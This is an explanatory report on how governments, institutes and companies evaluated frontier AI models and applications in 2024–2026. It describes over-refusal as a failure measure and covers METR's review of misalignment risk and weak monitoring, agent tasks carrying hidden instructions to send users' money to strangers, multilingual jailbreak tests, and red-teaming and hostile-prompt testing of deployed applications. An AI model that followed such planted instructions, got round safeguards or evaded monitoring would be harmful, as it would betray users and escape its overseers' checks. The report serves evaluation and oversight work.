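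The administration finished the framework by early August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Fortune's account suggests that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Smaller and open-source developers fear that buyers will see the tested models as government-approved.

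There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a published cyber test would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to the test. Secrecy about the rules and participants is harder to defend on these grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary process will have gaps if major developers stay out, officials define the covered models narrowly, or the review is too short. Without a list of participants, outsiders cannot tell whether major developers have stayed out.

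The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The arrangement would allow an outside check without revealing the tests, though it would add some time. The centers would be independent of the AI companies but less so of the government, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

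### Washington asks to go first

For most of its history, UK AISI has tested leading American models before release by arrangement with their developers. In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The report came two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

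UK AISI had already missed one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not provide and described as available only to a set of US organizations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but noted that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a US official who called the request for review standing policy for every new frontier model from an American company. OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US review, so both governments received at least one model before its public release.

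The US government wants time to secure its own systems first, and its reasoning has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software endangers American networks until someone repairs those flaws, and each additional holder increases the risk of a leak. But a long US review could leave no time for a British one. If the review takes the full 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, UK AISI can test only a product that people are already using. It could still find dangers, but too late to influence the release decision. Joint exercises between countries face the same difficulty, since every participant needs access.

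If the center does the American testing, the request also puts UK AISI behind a tester that receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's own budget. The NSA has its own staff and equipment, so the two budgets don't fully reflect what each government can do. They still suggest that the United States would lose a useful second opinion if British testers dropped out.

### White House control and the end of public reports

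The center used to publish some of its findings. In April 2026, for example, NIST announced its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. In June, White House officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. They also had it take down the May announcement of its agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a struggle behind these instructions, in which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted more say over testing. Some officials complained that the executive order had assigned a new group the work the center was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's power.

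Its leadership has also been unstable. The White House asked one director to resign within days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office.

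Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. A White House official told The Information that the senior staff were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

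Both arguments are plausible. A center that the White House ignores would achieve little, however independent its science. The critics describe a risk but no known case of an altered finding. However, the center stopped publishing its assessments at about the same time, so outsiders could not detect such a change. The original reason for the halt has also weakened, because the framework was complete by August, yet the Associated Press still found no new public reports in November. The center still publishes guidance on methods, and NIST is taking comments on its draft practices for uplift studies until February 22, 2027.

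### Evaluators whom companies invite

Private evaluators, which do not answer to a White House office, also test models before release. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted their work, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can still limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if developers hire their own outside evaluators. UK AISI answers that a state body can draw on intelligence about real threats, which private evaluators usually lack.

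In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could see what a week of querying a model would not reveal, such as how staff respond to warnings and whether the monitoring of AI agents works in practice. But long contact with a company can make an evaluator less willing to criticize it. The evaluator's independence also depends heavily on whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding and on who decides what the evaluator may publish.

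In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced models, completed an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing goals that people did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged the company's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

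This distinction matters for later models, because limited ability will no longer be a protection as models become more capable. But readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning, because the public version omits some of the examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator that publishes its conclusion without all the supporting examples at least warns readers that the public evidence is too favorable.

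### Minimum conditions and levels of access

AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, resources, freedom of analysis and transparency of method. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed therefore depends on the claim being tested. A few days of questioning may be enough to find a way around a model's refusals, but it cannot support a claim that the model has no hidden goals.

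Each of the other conditions prevents a different weakness in an evaluation. An evaluator with full access but only four days may have to skip the slower tests. An evaluator with enough time may still be unable to draw its own conclusions if the developer controls the analysis. Readers who do not know the method cannot tell whether an evaluation that found nothing was thorough.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code mentions best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes, but doesn't specify the access each requires. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap.

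| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested match in the EU code | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each answer | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
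| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The match with the code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect it to change as practice improves. The levels also do not correspond exactly to what UK AISI requests. Querying a helpful-only model, a version without refusals, counts as black-box access even though the model may be very dangerous if misused, while fine-tuning counts as white-box access. A developer could therefore offer AL1 and still give evaluators a helpful-only model.

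Choosing a level in advance is also difficult, because the right one depends on the model's capabilities, which the evaluators have yet to measure. With tiered testing, a developer could instead begin with AL1 or AL2 and agree beforehand which results would open the next level, if enough time remains before release.

### Weighing leaks against missed dangers

More access and time help because some dangerous behavior is rare. Suppose a model gives harmful help in a fraction p of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an evaluator sees none in n attempts is

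(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 300 attempts has a 74 percent chance of missing it. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to 5 percent. Users may make that many attempts within hours of a popular model's release. Grey-box access can help because an evaluator who sees the probabilities of different answers can estimate how likely a rare one is without waiting for it to appear. More time and information also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out whether a bug caused it.

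Giving evaluators more access also adds some risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues note that, in addition to the more obvious risk of theft, an evaluator working for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and they recommend controlled interfaces, which can let evaluators run some grey-box and white-box tests without holding the model's weights. Some of the more advanced protections are not yet practical at scale. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, still require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools struggle with very large computations.

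A simple comparison makes the trade-off clearer. Let d be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Let m₁ and m₂ be the chances of missing that ability with limited and with deeper access, and let H be the harm from releasing the model unawares. Let q be the added chance of a leak and L the harm a leak would do. If the developer acts on what the evaluators find, deeper access is worthwhile when

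d(m₁ − m₂)H > qL

In an invented example, d is 5 percent, and deeper access cuts the chance of a miss from 40 to 20 percent but adds a 0.1 percent chance of a leak. The left side is 0.01H and the right side is 0.001L, so deeper access is worthwhile unless a leak would do more than ten times the harm of an unwitting release. This illustrates why a small risk of leaks does not by itself justify shallow testing. The benefit shrinks if developers ignore the results. If they acted on only half of the findings, the break-even ratio would fall from ten to five.

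The security case for limiting access is strongest for a helpful-only model with advanced cyber abilities, because a thief would get those abilities without any safeguards. It also grows with the number of evaluators, since each new one brings a similar risk of a leak but finds fewer dangers that the others missed. This favors giving deep access to a few well-protected evaluators over giving limited access to many, and it lends some support to the US government's wish to limit who holds the country's most capable models. But it does not show that one government's testers are enough. If a second institute halved the remaining chance of a miss in the example, from 20 to 10 percent, giving it access would still be worthwhile unless a leak would do more than five times as much harm as unknowingly releasing a dangerous model.

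## Joint testing by several countries

Government institutes have also tested some models together. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ANSI, the American standards institute, reported in *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) that the United States was the first chair. The members planned to work on the risks of AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models, and risk assessment.

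In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government, which became its coordinator, described the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. The group's work changed less than its name, because the members had already carried out all three of their published joint exercises and had treated each as a study of testing methods rather than a verdict on whether a model was safe to release.

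### A pilot with one model and three scores

In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks, which tested school mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages. The first two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test jointly.

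Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9 percent on the mathematics benchmark, the British team at 94.8 and the American team at 96.4. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways, which explained the gap. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

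The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 82.7 for the American team, which refined its instructions and had the model reason before answering. Singapore and the United Kingdom used basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. None of these scores is a mistake, because a carefully tuned prompt better estimates the most a model can do, while a plain one may be closer to what an ordinary user gets.

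### Ten languages and a second strand on cybersecurity

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated up to 699 English prompts into languages including French, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Human annotators at the members' institutes then marked the same answers, and their verdict counted in the results.

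On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. They did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent). The disagreements typically involved answers in which a model gave a warning and then supplied the harmful content. In one prompt, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of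 the warning, but the human annotator considered it encouragement.

Differences in law also caused difficulties for the annotators. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The request was therefore harmless there and would not have been a valid test however well it was translated.

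The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity strand. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and on a benchmark that France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated the prompts so that members could check whether the language affected the model's skill. This time the members agreed on the prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that these changes made review faster than in the pilot.

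### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the other, on cybersecurity.

In Singapore's strand, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third kind, the request was innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

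The human annotators passed the larger model on about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one on about 23 percent. These rates are far lower than in the previous exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that the models often began a harmful task in Farsi but could not finish it, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Small differences between languages mean little, since a pass rate of 40 percent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points.

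Two other models served as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The judges were usually too lenient, for instance when an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question.

In the cybersecurity strand, testers from the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 capture-the-flag tasks and varied one setting at a time. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Results became more certain over the first five attempts at each task but hardly changed after that. Stronger agents may make better use of extra tokens, so these limits are a poor guide for testing current models.

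The finding most likely to last is that some tests were broken, so an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have underestimated both models. A search of one benchmark's logs found signs of a faulty test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

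### What members agreed on in 2026, and what they still dispute

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should state what an evaluation is for before they design it.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and choose settings to match.
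- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and the test conditions should resemble real use.
- Evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

Most of these points match problems from the exercises. They are also general enough for institutes with very different priorities to accept. NIST (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and says its center will keep advocating for US interests in the network.

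Members had not settled five other questions. They disagreed on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm, and on how flexible a common report template should be. They also left open what to test first, what to keep secret, and how to test whole systems instead of models.

Three institutes have since published their own answers to the last three questions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes those answers. France's institute would start with the decision a test is meant to inform, and run light tests before deep ones. Canada's favors openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous material such as biological test data and details of jailbreaks. Singapore's recommends realistic test environments and measuring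 how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

The network also completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. According to NAAIMES (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators and builds on existing NIST guidance. It covers automated evaluations. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2026) notes that a language model often scores these. In the 2025 exercises, scoring by language models was unreliable in several languages, so evaluators who follow the guide will still need people to check a sample of the scores.

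### Who designs the tests and who runs them

The eight points don't cover who should choose the tests or run the models. Adan and colleagues examine this with a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). Power is authority over an evaluation's design and over its infrastructure. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets models and computing power, including how long it can keep them. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the local setting. Independence, defined earlier, here includes the freedom to choose what to test.

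They also divide design authority into framework authority, which lets an institute decide what counts as harm and how to score it, and content authority, which lets it contribute tasks or translations under rules others have set. Combining design and infrastructure authority gives four arrangements.

| Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Name in PAAI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
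| Mostly others | Others | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's institute in the agent exercise |
| The evaluator | Others, or no models run | Dependent innovation | AfroBench |
| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Constrained independence | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
| Others | The evaluator | Execution without design | The EU's AI Office in the agent exercise |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to the joint exercises by coding every member's role in each one. This gave 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Seven are nearly empty because the pilot's report names only its three leaders. The table shows each institute's role in each exercise.

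| Institute | Pilot (2024) | Languages and cybersecurity (February 2025) | Agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Translation and analysis |
| United States | Led and ran models | Input to the analysis | Did not take part |
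| Australia | Not documented | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | Not documented | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translation and analysis | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Input to the analysis | Ran models |
| Kenya | Not documented | Annotation and analysis | Designed new parts |
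| Canada | Not documented | Translation and analysis | Translation and analysis |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya did more of the design between the second and third exercises, when its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Three other institutes that did not lead also designed new parts of the third exercise, and all three ran models. National wealth cannot fully explain the pattern, because Canada is rich and its role was much like Kenya's.

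Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring in the third exercise worked worst in the languages of people with little control over it. Kenya did not run the judges that marked Kiswahili, and India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, is not a member. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of authority caused the errors. In the second exercise, by contrast, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5 percent disagreement. The choice of judge and the amount of training data in each language may matter more than who was in charge.

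### Two African projects with modest computing needs

Adan and colleagues also applied PAAI to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They classified four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. All twelve relied on resources that would end when the project did.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. Its staff designed the study, trained and tested the models, and released them publicly. The work took about 20 hours on high-end processors. The Hewlett Foundation paid for it with a grant but had no say in the design. Adan and colleagues rate Sunbird's independence as high, limited mainly by cost.

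In the other case, researchers in Barcelona tested whether a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans would work in African hospitals. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans from 120 patients. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the design, training and analysis took place in Spain. Adan and colleagues attribute the African hospitals' small role to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. The price of computing does not explain it, because the Barcelona team needed only one ordinary graphics card.

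The Barcelona study was sound, and its model was highly accurate on the African data after being adjusted with scans from a few local patients. But when a developer updates such a model, hospitals in the Barcelona arrangement may have to wait for someone abroad to retest it, while a group like Sunbird could retest it itself if it found the money.

### What the records cannot show

Both datasets consist of evidence from published documents. An institute may have run models even if a report does not mention it, especially as reports tend to describe the leaders' work most fully. The documents also cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. Either may have preferred to specialize in languages. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how members divided the work.

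The twelve African projects are those with an adequate public record, so they cannot show how common each arrangement is across the continent. Three researchers coded every case and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not publish how often they had initially disagreed. Some of the codes are debatable. Lelapa AI and AfroBench both relied on free computing credits from technology companies, yet Lelapa is coded as having partial infrastructure authority and AfroBench as having none. Lelapa's venture funding gives it some protection if a provider withdraws, which may justify the difference, but a stricter coder could have put both in the same class. The records are most useful for showing that contributors to a test are often unable to run it, even when they are rich countries.

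### The case for letting one institute run everything

Central execution has two advantages. The pilot showed that three competent teams can get different scores from the same test because of small differences in their code. If one institute runs every language on one platform, a gap between French and Korean scores is less likely to come from the software. Fewer organizations also hold the model, which matters a great deal when the model is unreleased and dangerous.

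However, the pilot shows the risk of relying on a single team. If Singapore had run the mathematics test alone, its mistaken score of 89.9 percent would probably have gone uncorrected. The error emerged because two other institutes had run the same test. Using common code and having a second institute rerun part of the work would keep the results mostly comparable and still catch such mistakes. Australia and Japan did something close to this in the second exercise, when they independently reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests.

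Security concerns explain little about who ran the models in these three exercises, because nearly all the models tested were open. The exception was the larger agent in the fraud strand, and South Korea, which did not lead, also ran its own tests on that agent. Security is a much stronger reason to limit who runs unreleased models. A lead institute could keep such a model on its own machines and let others submit tests through a controlled interface.

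Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and receive direct access to the models on written, multi-year terms. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to reuse the data and tools they helped build. Dividing leadership by category need not make results less comparable, since everyone would still use the same rules within a category. It would take more coordination, and a small institute might reasonably decide to use its staff for other work.

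### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French initiative. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

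The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models that draws on the network's work. The framework will focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control over AI systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers agree to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. Signatories will also publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

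This goes further than the joint exercises because it includes companies that control leading models, whereas the institutes had mostly tested models that anyone could download. The repository could also make results more useful to outsiders, because the reports on the second and third exercises hid which model had earned which safety score.

The commitments are voluntary, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had no objection to the text but it would fail unless regulators followed it up. Another weakness is that Singapore and the United Kingdom, which led all three exercises, were not among the six signatory countries,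 although the British prime minister took part in the meeting and offered UK AISI's help. Washington's request to test new American models first may still delay foreign evaluators' access to them.

A public repository would make it easier for institutes like Canada's and Kenya's to see what others had found. To check a result, they would also need the test settings, the test items and access to the model.

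## Shared facilities for testing applications in use

The joint exercises mostly tested models, but people usually encounter AI through an application. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) illustrates the difference with hallucination, when a model makes something up. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact. A customer service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent connected to the payment system might send someone the wrong refund.

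The parts around a model, such as a filter that may catch a bad answer, can make an application safer than the model alone, but each part can also fail. The model's score is therefore not enough to determine how well the application does its job.

### What an evaluation boundary records

Kalkar and colleagues list six items that an evaluator should record to show where a finding applies. For a tool that scores job applicants, the record might include:

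- **System:** the version tested, the language model inside it, and its connection to the employer's applicant database.
- **Purpose:** the uses it permits and excludes, such as first-round screening but not final selection, and where it operates.
- **People:** who operates the tool, which applicants it affects, and which decisions a recruiter still makes.
- **Data and tools:** the resumes, job descriptions and outside software that influence the scores.
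- **Controls:** the safeguards that the finding covers, such as a recruiter's review of rejected applicants.
- **Exclusions:** what the evaluator did not examine, such as the treatment of disabled applicants, and how this limits the conclusion.

No one could afford to repeat every test for each new setting, so a shared facility has to decide how closely its tests should match each setting.

| Facility | Who chooses the task | Who tests | What the public sees |
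|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's ARIA program | NIST | People and fixed prompts, under NIST's rules | Methods and some scores |
| Singapore's sandbox | The company that built or deployed the application | An outside testing firm | A case study without the results |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | The company, in a plan agreed with a national authority | The company, under the authority's supervision | The final report, if both sides agree |

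### NIST's ARIA program

NIST, which also hosts the AITE venue, created the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program to study how applications behave when people use them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications.

NIST chose three everyday tasks to stand in for more serious ones. In the first, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In the second, it planned meals around a user's dietary needs, which represented the risks of personalization. The third was travel planning, where an application might confidently state something false.

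The pilot tested applications at three levels. Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs safe for someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip, and then filled out a questionnaire. Seven people annotated 508 of the resulting conversations. They counted a violation when an application released prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so an application could not score well by refusing everything.

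NIST (2025) combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into a Contextual Robustness Index. Scores run up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. In the three published examples, the overall score equals the highest of the scores at the three levels.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
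| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because they did different tasks. Comparisons within each row are more useful. The fixed prompts made the travel application look safer than it did in field testing, and the meal planner look riskier. The questionnaires explain only part of this, since the annotators' labels alone show the same pattern. But the fixed-prompt scores come from three to eight prompts per task, so they are weak estimates of how the applications would score on a larger set of prompts.

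Annotators also had difficulty deciding what counted as a violation. In the annotations that NIST calls non-calibrated, they found a violation in 29 percent of their yes-or-no judgments and could not tell in another 111 cases. In the calibrated annotations, the figure was 18 percent. The two sets may cover different conversations, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about any single violation rate.

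The choice of tasks can also be criticized, because an application that withholds television spoilers may still reveal a medical record. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the team deliberately chose harms that could arise in many sectors. Later rounds will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. NIST does not offer ARIA as certification, so the pilot may be best judged as a trial of methods.

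The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day ARIA red-teaming event in October 2024, where about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. The results stayed unpublished, reportedly because of political pressure.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore's program lets companies bring their own tasks. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started a pilot in February 2025 that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists applications including a scam checker, an airport chatbot and an assistant for detecting money laundering. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, though seven of these were in beta or open only to a limited group.

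Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. Fourtitude, which supplies chatbots to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. CheckMate feared that attackers would get its scam checker to label fraudulent messages as authentic. Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. A general safety benchmark would probably have missed all three problems.

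Changi General Hospital's experience shows why it is useful to test the steps inside an application. The hospital's tool reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. The hospital had been using an off-the-shelf measure of summary quality. Such a measure may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

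The testing firm SoftServe compared both the facts and the recommendation with experts' answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains that the recommendation was sometimes right even when a fact was wrong, because different facts can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, which could lead to wrong advice for another patient.

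The hospital hoped to use the tool without having staff check every summary, but the test covered only about 100 reports. Even if all 100 summaries had been correct, the true error rate could have been as high as 3 percent, since a tool with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 100 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The actual results are confidential.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Tests run on the deployer's or tester's own systems because the program does not provide a software environment. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay between the deployer and tester unless they ask to share them. Regulators may observe unless a participant refuses, and nobody certifies the application. By May 2026 the program had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according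 to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total appears to include the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13.

### One hiring agent from entry to report

One of those 13 was Savos, a hiring agent from the recruitment software company impress.ai. To enter the sandbox, a company applies to IMDA and the foundation, which assess the application and introduce possible testers. The company then chooses a tester through commercial discussions. Savos's tester was Asenion, whose predecessor, Fairly AI, had tested another hiring tool in the pilot.

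AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes a test of three features. Resume Scoring compares an applicant's resume with the job description. ScaleScreen interviews applicants by chat and chooses its own follow-up questions, with no human in the loop. Talent Lens lets recruiters write their own prompts to assess qualities such as cultural fit. The two companies chose five risks to test: hallucination, undesirable content, data leakage, manipulation through hostile prompts, and bias.

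For ScaleScreen, Asenion used a library of hostile prompts and generated new ones to suit the conversation. A language model judged the answers, and people could overrule it. One successful attack counted as a failure, so Asenion then stopped testing that risk. Otherwise it aimed to continue until it was 95 percent confident that the failure rate was at most 1 percent. This takes 299 independent attempts without a failure, by the same calculation as for the hospital's reports.

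Stopping at the first success saves money, but it doesn't show whether the attack works once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. The 1 percent limit also applies only to attacks like those Asenion tried, and a more inventive attacker might succeed more often.

The other two features produce scores, so Asenion checked them for bias using synthetic resumes. It calculated impact ratios by race, gender and the combination of the two, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires. An impact ratio divides one group's rate of favorable results by the rate of the most favored group. If 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women received a high score, the ratio for women would be 0.76. That would fail the common four-fifths rule, which AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) gives as the threshold in Fairly AI's earlier test. For Savos, Asenion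 also created a second set of resumes that matched Singapore's population, because a test based on American demographics might miss bias against groups there.

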